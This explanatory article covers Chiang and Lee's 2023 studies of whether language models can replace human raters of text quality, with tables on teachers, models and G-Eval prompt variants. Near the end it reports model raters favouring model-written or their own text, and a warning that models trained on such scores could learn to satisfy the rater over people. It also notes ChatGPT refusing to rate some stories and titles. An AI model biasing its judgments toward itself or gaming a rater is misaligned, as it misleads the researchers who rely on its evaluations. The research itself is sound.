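# Chiang and Lee's studies of whether language models can replace human evaluators

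## Rating text quality, and the proposal to let a language model do it

In 2023 Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee of National Taiwan University published two studies on using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to rate the quality of written text. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* gave several models the instructions that human raters receive and compared the models' ratings with those of English teachers. The strongest models, like the teachers, rated human-written stories above machine-written ones. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* examined which details of the prompt, the text given to the model, bring its ratings closer to human ones. Asking the model to explain its ratings helped, but adding evaluation steps that the model had written itself, as the G-Eval method does, did not reliably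 help.

### Why researchers pay people to rate text

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build programs that summarize, translate and write. To find out whether a new program is better than an old one, they need to measure how good its output is. The most popular automatic measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that the output shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote for the same task.

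Word overlap with a reference text is a poor measure of quality. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys about twenty years of criticism of such measures. A summary can reuse most of the reference's words and still get the central fact wrong. The problem is worse for open-ended tasks such as story writing, because a prompt has countless good continuations and most of them share few words with any one reference. Several studies of news summaries found little or no correlation between the overlap measure ROUGE and human judgments. Researchers still use ROUGE out of habit. Every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the field's main conferences in 2021 reported it, and 69% reported no other metric.

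So researchers ask people to judge the text, most often by rating it on a Likert scale, which usually runs from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, call human evaluation the field's accepted "litmus test" of quality, but add that hardly anyone checks whether a repeat would support the same conclusions. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and a larger group of colleagues (2023) looked for earlier human evaluations to repeat and found that only 13% of papers had enough obtainable information and low enough barriers to be candidates. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made a repeat of doubtful value.

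Poor record-keeping explains part of this. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count of 478 questions about text quality in published evaluations. The researchers who ran those evaluations had not defined the quality being rated for 279 of the questions, and had not reported the wording that raters saw for 311. They used "fluency" for 15 different criteria. Even a well-documented study is hard to repeat, since the original raters may be unavailable, and those who return have already seen the task.

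The raters are a further difficulty. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited 780 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and asked each to judge whether five passages came from a person or a machine. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine passages came from OpenAI's GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from its successor, GPT-3. Some took spelling and grammar mistakes as a sign of a machine, and others as a sign of a human.

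### Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers

The first of Chiang and Lee's studies builds on an experiment by Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a Reddit user and one by a version of GPT-2 with extra training on such stories. Both stories were cut to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Workers had to be in English-speaking countries and have good approval records. Three English teachers did the same task.

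| Raters and set-up | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story only | Human (range over three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, one kind of story only | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories together | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
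| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw only human stories or only GPT-2 stories, the two kinds received similar average ratings. Karpinska and colleagues ran the human-story task on three days with three sets of workers, and the averages varied so much that, depending on the day, GPT-2 could match the human writers on grammar, coherence, relevance or likability. Many workers can hardly have read the stories, since about 42% of the ratings came from people whose median time was under 40 seconds a story, and one prolific worker had a median of 13 seconds. The teachers rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 scored slightly higher. Three more certified teachers, whom the researchers hired through the freelance site Upwork, also rated the human stories higher on coherence, relevance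 and likability.

The workers and the teachers rated the stories under different conditions. No worker could join more than one experiment, so when human and GPT-2 stories were rated separately, each worker saw only one kind. The same three teachers rated both kinds, a week apart. When workers saw a human and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together, they too rated GPT-2's lower on coherence, relevance and likability. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that people who read only incoherent text rate it more generously. Expertise probably still matters, since the gaps between human and GPT-2 scores are wider for the teachers than for the workers on all three qualities, but some of the workers' failure to distinguish the two kinds comes from having nothing to compare the stories with.

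Based on the experiment, Chiang and Lee hired teachers as their human raters instead of using Mechanical Turk. They also used its task to test models, since a useful rater should rate the human-written stories above GPT-2's.

### LLM evaluation, step by step

Chiang and Lee give a language model the same instructions, sample and question as a human rater. They call this procedure LLM evaluation.

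1. The prompt opens with a description of the task, which is to rate a story fragment after reading it in full. The wording still carries the warning for human workers that the researchers will "reject submissions from workers that are clearly spamming the task".
2. The story follows, with a line to mark where it ends.
3. A question names the quality to rate. The criterion sits inside the question: for cohesiveness, the model has to say how well the sentences "fit together". For relevance, the prompt also includes the idea on which the writer based the story.
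4. A closing phrase sets the scale, from 1 to 5 with 1 as the lowest.
5. The model answers in its own words, usually in several sentences. A teacher, by contrast, ticks one of five boxes on an online form.
6. A short program turns the answer into a number. It deletes the strings "1-5", "out of 5" and "/5", then takes the first number that remains.

Without the deletions, the program would record a 1 for an answer such as "On a scale of 1-5, I would give this story a 4 out of 5." The rule is crude and would fail on an answer that mentioned 3 spelling mistakes before giving its rating. Chiang and Lee wrote it after looking through the models' answers and found it sufficient for those. They kept the rare half-marks, such as 4.5. They read ChatGPT's answers themselves because at the time they could reach it only through its website.

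In the second study, Chiang and Lee add to the prompt a definition of the quality and the criteria for rating it, placed before the sample. The prompt then consists of a task description, the criteria, the sample and a question.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. In the story experiment, Chiang and Lee sampled three answers per question from each model, to parallel the use of three human raters, except for ChatGPT, where a query limit restricted them to one. In the second study, they usually averaged 20 answers to get the model's rating.

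Rating 200 stories cost US$140 per teacher, but less than US$5 with the best model available through OpenAI's programming interface. Recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week, while the model took a few hours. Chiang and Lee also argue that anyone who knows the model, the settings and the random seed has a better chance of repeating the result than someone who must find the same teachers. They concede one weakness in this argument, that a company can change or withdraw its model.

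### How to compare two raters

The simplest measure is the Likert mean, the average rating over a set of texts. It can show that a rater prefers human-written stories as a group, but not whether two raters like the same stories. A strict rater will also have a lower mean than a lenient one, even if both rank the stories in the same order.

Inter-annotator agreement asks how far several raters give the same item the same rating. Both Karpinska's group and Chiang and Lee measure it with Krippendorff's alpha:

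α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The chance term is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to items at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that raters agree less than expected by chance. The correction can make a large difference. The three teachers Karpinska and colleagues hired all agreed on the grammar rating for 24.5% of the GPT-2 stories and on the relevance rating for 25.5%, but alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. The grammar ratings clustered near the top of the scale, where raters often match by chance, while the relevance ratings were spread across it.

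Alpha has a different meaning for a model. Chiang and Lee calculate it over three answers from the same model, so it measures how consistent those answers are. A model that gives the same poor judgment three times can still have a high alpha.

The other two measures compare a model with people directly. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. With x for the human ratings, y for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for their means:

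r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

If a model rates every text exactly one point below the teachers, r is still 1, because a constant difference in strictness does not affect it.

Kendall's τ (tau) uses only the order. It takes every possible pair of texts and checks whether both raters put the same one higher. With C agreeing pairs, D disagreeing pairs and n texts:

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

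Suppose a teacher ranks four stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and a model ranks the same stories 1, 3, 2, 4. The teacher and the model agree on the order of five of the six possible pairs of stories and disagree only on the middle two, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Pearson's r for the same ranks is 0.8.

Real ratings contain many ties, because hundreds of texts are rated on a five-point scale. Two hundred stories make 19,900 pairs, and even if a rater used all five ratings equally often, 3,900 of those pairs would tie. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, so a common variant, τ-b, reduces the denominator to allow for ties. If a teacher rates four stories 3, 4, 4, 5 and a model rates them 3, 4, 5, 5, the two agree on the order of four pairs, disagree on none, and each have one tie. The plain formula gives 4/6 = 0.67, and τ-b gives 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. Averaging several ratings per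 text makes ties rarer, since an average of three ratings can fall on thirds of a point.

Chiang and Lee follow a textbook scheme that calls a τ of 0.3 or more a strong correlation, 0.2 to 0.3 moderate and 0.1 to 0.2 weak. These labels need some care because, without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that two raters put 65 of every 100 pairs in the same order, when 50 would be expected by chance.

The second study uses r and τ in a meta-evaluation, a test of a rating method that correlates its ratings with existing human ratings of the same texts. One of its datasets has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Chiang and Lee calculate r once over all 1,600 summaries. They calculate τ separately within each article's 16 summaries and average the 100 results, to test whether the model can rank summaries of the same article. This difference in grouping can make the two figures diverge,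 apart from any difference between the formulas.

### Who had the idea first

Chiang and Lee submitted the first study to the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) on 13 January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They describe it as the first paper to propose LLMs as an alternative to human evaluation. In a footnote, they explain that they had found no other paper with the idea when they submitted theirs, but came across three during the review. Huang and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on explaining implicit hate speech, Wang and colleagues had tested it as a judge of generated text, and Gilardi and colleagues had compared it with crowd workers at labelling texts. These three papers and the first version of G-Eval all came out in February or March 2023. The idea was already widespread by the time Chiang and Lee's paper appeared in the ACL proceedings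 that July.

Who had the idea first also depends on how narrowly one defines it. Programs that imitate human raters are older than LLMs of this kind. Gehrmann and colleagues trace back to 2012 a program that rated summaries without any reference text, and later versions were built on pretrained language models. Those programs learned from collections of human ratings, whereas the models in LLM evaluation received only the instructions, with no rated examples.

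## Side-by-side comparison: English teachers and models rate the same texts

Chiang and Lee hired three certified English teachers and gave them 400 story fragments like those Karpinska and colleagues had used, 200 by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2. The teachers did not know who had written the stories. They rated each one from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the prompt.

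Four language models answered the same questions. T0 is a freely downloadable model with extra training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Text-curie-001 and the stronger text-davinci-003 are versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback to follow instructions. ChatGPT is a descendant of InstructGPT with further training on conversations.

### Average ratings

Each cell below gives the average for the human stories, the average for the GPT-2 stories and, in brackets, the human stories' lead.

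| Rater | Grammar | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 (+0.20) | 4.29 / 3.19 (+1.10) | 3.78 / 2.59 (+1.19) | 3.35 / 2.38 (+0.97) |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 (+0.11) | 2.98 / 3.02 (−0.04) | 3.18 / 3.00 (+0.18) | 2.93 / 2.82 (+0.11) |
| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 (−0.04) | 2.82 / 2.82 (0.00) | 2.85 / 2.86 (−0.01) | 3.06 / 3.01 (+0.05) |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 (+0.15) | 4.54 / 4.26 (+0.28) | 3.99 / 3.84 (+0.15) | 4.40 / 4.02 (+0.38) |
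| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 (+0.85) | 3.55 / 2.48 (+1.07) | 2.44 / 1.59 (+0.85) | 3.29 / 2.02 (+1.27) |

The teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT all rated the human-written stories higher on all four qualities, and the differences were statistically significant for both models. T0 and text-curie-001 showed no clear preference, so training a model to follow instructions does not by itself make it a usable rater. T0's three ratings of the same story matched for only 4% to 10% of stories, depending on the quality. Picking among the five possible ratings at random would produce a match for 4%.

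Text-davinci-003 also rated the human stories higher than GPT-2's, but by a much smaller margin than the teachers did. On likability, the human stories led by 1.19 points with the teachers, 0.85 with ChatGPT and only 0.15 with text-davinci-003. The last margin is small partly because text-davinci-003 gave most stories a score close to 4. But it is still the smallest after dividing by the standard deviation of each rater's scores, at about 0.4, compared with 1.0 for the teachers and 1.1 for ChatGPT. With 200 stories of each kind, even a weak preference reaches statistical significance, but a researcher comparing two programs closer in quality than Reddit users and GPT-2 might see no difference.

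ChatGPT's lead for cohesiveness almost equals the teachers', but its lead for grammar is four times theirs. One teacher later objected that ChatGPT counted punctuation errors as grammar errors, which may partly explain the difference. When asked to rate likability, ChatGPT sometimes replied that an AI cannot enjoy a story, and Chiang and Lee then generated new answers until one contained a rating. ChatGPT gave low ratings to violent or rude stories, probably because OpenAI had trained it to avoid harmful content.

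### Ratings of single stories

After reviewers commented on the study, Chiang and Lee also used Kendall's τ to test whether text-davinci-003 and the teachers gave higher ratings to the same stories. They calculated it separately for the 200 human stories (the first figure in each cell) and the 200 GPT-2 stories (the second).

| Quality | Teachers and text-davinci-003 | One teacher and another |
|---|---|---|
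| Grammar | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.15 |
| Cohesiveness | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.18 |
| Likability | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Relevance | 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 |

All the correlations between the model and the teachers are positive and statistically significant, but most are low. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.12 would mean that the model and the teachers put 56 of every 100 pairs of stories in the same order, and a τ of 0.43 would mean about 72. Relevance is the easiest quality to agree on because a rater mainly has to check whether the story addresses the prompt. Grammar may be harder because the instructions do not define it.

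The model's and teachers' columns are not directly comparable because Chiang and Lee calculated the correlations differently. For the model's column, they averaged the three teachers' ratings of each story and correlated that with the average of three answers from text-davinci-003. For the teachers' column, they correlated single teachers in pairs. Averaging cancels out some of each rater's quirks and so tends to raise a correlation. With this advantage, the model's correlations are about as high as the teachers' and higher on likability, but they are still lower on grammar and cohesiveness. A fairer test would compare the model with one teacher at a time.

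ChatGPT's preference for human-written stories was much closer in size to the teachers' than text-davinci-003's was. However, Chiang and Lee did not calculate τ for ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether it favored the same individual stories as the teachers.

The teachers' ratings are an uncertain standard for judging single stories. On relevance, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 for the human stories and −0.03 for the GPT-2 stories, about what chance would produce, even though their τ was around 0.4. Some teachers were probably stricter than others, so they ranked the stories in a similar order but gave them different scores, which lowers alpha but not τ. On likability both measures were low, with an alpha of −0.21 for the GPT-2 stories, so there was little shared opinion for a model to match.

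### Changing the order, the wording and the temperature

In the main experiment, the teachers rated all the GPT-2 stories first and then all the human ones, without a long break. They reported needing five to ten stories to settle on a standard. If their standards drifted after that, the drift would look like a difference between human and machine writing.

Reviewers asked why the stories were not mixed, so Chiang and Lee hired three other teachers to rate all 400 in random order. These teachers also preferred the human stories on cohesiveness (4.35 against 3.49), likability (3.46 against 2.89) and relevance (3.71 against 2.37). The grammar averages were almost equal (3.89 against 3.88), although two of the three teachers still rated the human stories higher. The human stories' lead on likability fell from 1.19 to 0.57. Because both the teachers and the order had changed, it is impossible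 to tell which caused the drop.

Text-davinci-003's ratings were steadier. When Chiang and Lee changed its prompt to tell it that it was a human worker hired to rate stories, or to ask it to explain its decision, no average rating moved by more than 0.23. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, from 1 to 0, most ratings dropped slightly, by 0.17 at most. The human stories still scored higher on all four qualities under every setting.

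Such shifts are small on a five-point scale, but so are the differences between text-davinci-003's ratings of human and GPT-2 stories. At temperature 0 it gave the human stories an average of 4.07 for grammar, the same average it gave the GPT-2 stories at temperature 1. Chiang and Lee stress that its scores are only worth comparing when the instructions are the same, and the temperature results suggest that the settings should match too. These checks cover only average ratings, not whether the model agreed with the teachers on individual stories.

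### What the teachers thought of ChatGPT's explanations

ChatGPT usually gave reasons for its ratings and referred to particular sentences in the story. Chiang and Lee showed the teachers its ratings and explanations for four stories, a high-rated and a low-rated one from each source, and asked whether they agreed. To avoid prejudice against AI, they told the teachers that another teacher had written the ratings and explanations.

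Three teachers judging four qualities of four stories makes 48 verdicts. Counted from the replies printed in the study's appendix, they are:

| Quality | Agree | Partly agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Cohesiveness | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Likability | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Relevance | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 2 | 16 |

Chiang and Lee write that the teachers "mostly agree" with ChatGPT. That is true across all four qualities combined, but much of the agreement is on relevance. On the other three qualities, the teachers fully agreed in 19 of 36 cases.

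Some of the disagreements are over one point on the scale, and others are about how to read the story. One fragment follows a sniper who looks through a telescopic sight into one hotel window after another. ChatGPT rated its cohesiveness 2 because it jumps between scenes and characters without transitions. A teacher replied that the scenes change because the sniper is looking into different rooms. The teachers still found ChatGPT's explanations reasonable overall, and said that some disagreement is normal because rating stories is so subjective. Four stories, chosen for their high or low ratings, are too few to estimate how often teachers would agree with ChatGPT in general.

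### Altered news titles

The second task uses texts altered by adversarial attacks, which change a text so that a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, gets it wrong. The attacks in this task replace words with supposed synonyms, but the replacements often change the meaning. In one example, "Alltel buys Cingular properties" became "Alltel uses Cingular properties".

Chiang and Lee took 100 pairs of original and altered news titles for each of three attacks (Textfooler, PWWS and BAE). Three teachers and two models, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, rated how fluent the titles were and how well the altered ones preserved the original meaning. Each cell shows the fluency rating first, then the meaning rating.

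| Titles | Teachers | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 / – | 4.32 / 5.00 | 4.33 / 4.56 |
| Textfooler | 2.17 / 1.88 | 2.12 / 2.06 | 3.71 / 2.37 |
| PWWS | 2.16 / 1.85 | 2.42 / 2.49 | 3.62 / 3.21 |
| BAE | 3.01 / 3.02 | 3.71 / 3.71 | 4.16 / 3.69 |

The models' ratings for the meaning of original titles come from a check in which they compared each title with itself. ChatGPT averaged a perfect 5.00, and text-davinci-003 averaged 4.56.

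Both models, like the teachers, rated the original titles as the most fluent and BAE's as the best of the altered ones. But the ratings differ widely on how much fluency the altered titles lost. The teachers gave Textfooler's titles 2.17 for fluency and text-davinci-003 gave them 3.71, so anyone relying on that model would greatly underestimate the loss of fluency.

ChatGPT also rated PWWS as more fluent than Textfooler, while the teachers' average ratings for the two were nearly equal. Chiang and Lee argue that ChatGPT's ranking matches the majority's, because two of the three teachers rated PWWS higher. But one of those two gave PWWS 1.40 and Textfooler 1.36, a difference too small to show much of a preference. Text-davinci-003 rated Textfooler as more fluent than PWWS.

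### Cost, repeatability and other claimed advantages

The teachers' fees for the main story experiment came to US$840, while text-davinci-003 cost less than US$10. But T0 and text-curie-001 could not distinguish human stories from GPT-2's, and a researcher can find out whether a model has this problem only by testing it on texts whose quality is already known. For a new kind of text, that usually means paying people first, so the saving comes from using the model many times afterwards.

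The argument about repeatability has held up less well. According to OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, the company announced the retirement of text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003 on 6 July 2023, the month the study appeared in the ACL proceedings, and shut both down on 4 January 2024. It has also long since replaced the December 2022 and January 2023 versions of ChatGPT that Chiang and Lee used. T0, which failed the test, was the only one of the four models that researchers could download, keep and run themselves.

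Choosing a dated version of a model only postpones the problem. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, used fixed versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 so that the models would not change between ratings. OpenAI shut down the ChatGPT version in September 2024 and the GPT-4 version in March 2026. Researchers can still hire three English teachers, however. Chiang and Lee did so twice, and the second group confirmed the preference for human stories on three of the four qualities. The argument would be stronger for models that researchers can download and store.

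Chiang and Lee claim two further advantages for models. A model rates each story without being influenced by the ones before it, so the order of the stories does not matter. They concede that some researchers may want raters to adjust their standards as they see more examples. A model can also spare people from reading violent or hateful texts. Yet ChatGPT declined to answer questions about two stories and three news titles because of such content, and Chiang and Lee left these out of its results.

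Chiang and Lee list several limits of the method. Models can have false beliefs about the world, which makes them unsuitable for tasks that depend on facts. Safety training can bias them towards upbeat answers. They may have no emotions, which makes their ratings of emotional qualities questionable, and the models of the time could not see the fonts and layout that guide human raters. Chiang and Lee also warn that other changes to the instructions might affect the ratings more than the two they tried. They recommend LLM evaluation as a quick, cheap check during a system's development, and human evaluation before its release. They advise against giving up human evaluation because people are the ones who will use the systems.

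### Better writers than GPT-2

The story experiment only compares stories written by Reddit users with stories generated by a medium-sized version of GPT-2. The teachers gave GPT-2's stories only 2.38 for relevance. A model can pass this test by detecting that a story is incoherent or ignores its prompt, which is far easier than choosing between two competent texts.

Shen and colleagues tested closer comparisons like these. They used 1,200 news summaries written by 12 programs and rated by experts on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. When ChatGPT gave a reason and then a score, it agreed with the experts on which program was better in an average of 58.5 of the 66 pairs. Among the 11 pairs with the closest expert ratings, it agreed in only 7.

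Shen and colleagues also calculated, for each program, how well ChatGPT's ratings of its summaries correlated with the experts' ratings. The correlation tended to be lower for better programs, most clearly for consistency and fluency. GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern, most strongly for relevance. They conclude that model ratings may become less reliable as summarizers improve. Part of the decline may occur because the best programs averaged above 4.7 out of 5 for consistency, and when nearly all the human ratings are 5s, there is little variation left to correlate with. Twelve programs are also a small sample. The decline is still a practical problem because researchers mostly want to compare good systems.

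Model raters may also favour text written by models. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate news summaries by freelance writers and by text-davinci-003, which Chiang and Lee had used as a rater. Human judges had already compared the summaries. GPT-4 gave the machine-written summaries higher average scores where the judges preferred them, where they saw no difference, and even where they preferred the human ones. The story experiment found the reverse with GPT-2.

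Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart, and the judges hardly agreed, with an alpha of 0.07. The second is that GPT-4 may rate summaries by the same criteria a model uses to write them. Low agreement makes the judges' preferences a weak standard, but it does not explain why GPT-4's scores favored the same side in all three groups. Liu and colleagues also warn that if developers trained models on such scores, the models could learn to satisfy the rater's criteria instead of people's.

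Preferring model-written text in general is different from a model preferring its own text. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product. All five chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text.

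Newer models do favour their own writing in at least one field. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from physicians, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models favoured their own. Each comparison concerns a single answer, so differences in quality between answers cannot explain the result. But the measure includes no physicians' ratings, so it cannot show whose ranking was closer to a doctor's.

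*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) included human ratings of more than 5,000 answers and summaries written by nine older models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own texts higher than the human ratings warranted, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Most of the effects were small, but the bias was about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, so it could change which of the two ranked higher.

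## Prompt experiments: which parts of G-Eval help

In their second study, Chiang and Lee measured how prompt wording affects a model's agreement with people about individual texts. They started from G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues had posted online on 29 March 2023, and changed one part of the method at a time.

### How G-Eval produces a score

Liu and colleagues begin the prompt with a description of the task and the criteria for one quality. The criteria for coherence, for example, require a news summary to be well organized and not just "a heap of related information". They then add the line "Evaluation Steps:" and let the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: read the article and identify its key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.

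They call this list auto-CoT, short for automatic chain of thought. The name is a little misleading, because in ordinary chain-of-thought prompting a model works through a particular problem in writing before it answers. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps once, before seeing any summary, and the same list goes into every rating prompt.

The prompt ends with a form marked "scores ONLY", where the model fills in a number. Liu and colleagues noticed two problems with these numbers. The model often gives most texts the same score, such as 3, and it almost always answers in whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals. So they weight each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model gives it:

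score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose the model gives one summary a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and another summary a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. Its most likely answer is 3 for both, but the weighted scores are 3.4 and 3.1. GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it answer 20 times and estimated each probability as the share of answers with that score. The weighted score is then the average of the 20 answers, which Chiang and Lee also calculate.

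To find out how much each part of G-Eval contributes, Liu and colleagues removed parts and compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings of news summaries. They measured the correlation with Spearman's ρ (rho), which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of raw scores.

| Version of G-Eval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as printed | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
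| Complete | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| No auto-CoT | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| No task description, criteria or auto-CoT | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

The printed averages do not match the means of the four columns beside them, but auto-CoT's gain is small either way, at 0.014 or 0.016. The human-written task description and criteria add about 0.055 by the recalculated means. The weighting raises the printed average ρ from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowers Kendall's τ from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher τ without weighting to ties, because whole-number scores often tie and a tied pair does not count as a disagreement.

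### What Chiang and Lee measured

Auto-CoT's gain was small, so Chiang and Lee wanted to know whether it was statistically significant and whether it held for other models and texts. They used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) because they had little access to GPT-4. They also tried falcon-40b-instruct, then the best open model on a public leaderboard, but it could not follow the rating instructions well.

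They took human ratings from two datasets that Liu and colleagues had also used. SummEval is the collection of 1,600 news summaries, rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content). Topical-Chat has 360 possible replies, six for each of 60 conversations. People rated each reply from 1 to 3 for how natural, coherent and engaging it was, and 0 or 1 for groundedness (whether it used a fact supplied with the conversation).

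In the main results, r is computed over all the texts at once (dataset level), while τ is computed for each article or conversation and then averaged (document level). A model that orders the six replies to every conversation correctly but scores some conversations much more strictly than others has a perfect document-level correlation but an imperfect dataset-level one.

Chiang and Lee computed r at the dataset level partly so that they could use Williams's test, which checks whether two raters' correlations with the same human ratings differ by more than chance would explain. With SummEval's 1,600 summaries, even small differences can be statistically significant. The test also treats the summaries as independent, although they come from only 100 articles, so it may make the SummEval results look more certain than they are.

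### Evaluation steps that the model wrote

In the first comparison, ChatGPT gave only a score, as in G-Eval, with or without the auto-CoT steps in its prompt. The correlations are from the study's preprint. Chiang and Lee published the final version in December 2023 as *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, and its abstract gives the same conclusions.

| Dataset and quality | r without steps | r with steps | τ without steps | τ with steps |
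|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.359 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.370 | 0.185 | 0.286 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.319 | 0.177 | 0.203 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.403 | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.358 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.468 | 0.404 | 0.391 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
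| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.566 |

On SummEval, the auto-CoT steps raised r for coherence, consistency and relevance and lowered it for fluency. All four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the differences for naturalness, coherence and engagingness were not significant, and r for groundedness fell. Chiang and Lee conclude that auto-CoT brings no consistent and meaningful improvement.

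That verdict slightly understates the benefit on SummEval, where the steps raised τ for all four qualities, including fluency, by between 0.03 and 0.11. With the steps, ChatGPT was better at ranking summaries of the same article, which is what a researcher comparing summarizers needs. On Topical-Chat, the steps raised τ for naturalness but lowered it for the other three qualities.

The Topical-Chat results also depend on how one calculates r. An appendix to the preprint gives document-level results, in which the steps raise r for groundedness from 0.666 to 0.685 instead of lowering it. The effect also changes direction for naturalness and coherence. Only engagingness gets worse under both calculations. The safest reading is that auto-CoT made no dependable difference on this dataset, and that the "drastic" loss Chiang and Lee report for groundedness deserves little weight.

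They also tested the steps together with an instruction to give a rating and then explain it. On Topical-Chat, the steps raised r for naturalness (0.524 to 0.554), coherence (0.477 to 0.512) and engagingness (0.567 to 0.613) and lowered it for groundedness (0.580 to 0.555). Chiang and Lee take this as further evidence that auto-CoT is not particularly useful, but three gains out of four could equally be a reason to keep it. They did not report whether these differences were significant.

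They think the effect is weak because the steps often just paraphrase the criteria. The fluency steps, for example, tell the model to read the summary, evaluate its fluency and provide the rating. But the coherence steps tell it to check whether the summary covers the article's key points, which is closer to relevance. Coherence still gained more than any other quality. Machine-written steps can therefore change what the model is rating, so researchers should read them before using them. Liu and colleagues print one list, for rating how engaging a reply is, that ends with a request for a brief explanation, although the form below it permits only a score.

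### Four ways to ask for a rating

Chiang and Lee then left out auto-CoT and compared four instructions for the model's output:

- Score only keeps G-Eval's form, which permits nothing but a number.
- Free text replaces the form with a question, such as how coherent the summary is on a scale of 1 to 5, and leaves the answer unrestricted, as in LLM evaluation.
- Rate-explain keeps the form but tells the model to write its rating first and the reasons on the next line.
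- Analyze-rate tells the model to write a concise analysis of the text first and then its rating.

On SummEval, the correlations with human ratings were:

| Instruction | Coherence r | Consistency r | Fluency r | Relevance r | Mean r | Mean τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Free text | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Rate-explain | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
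| Analyze-rate | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

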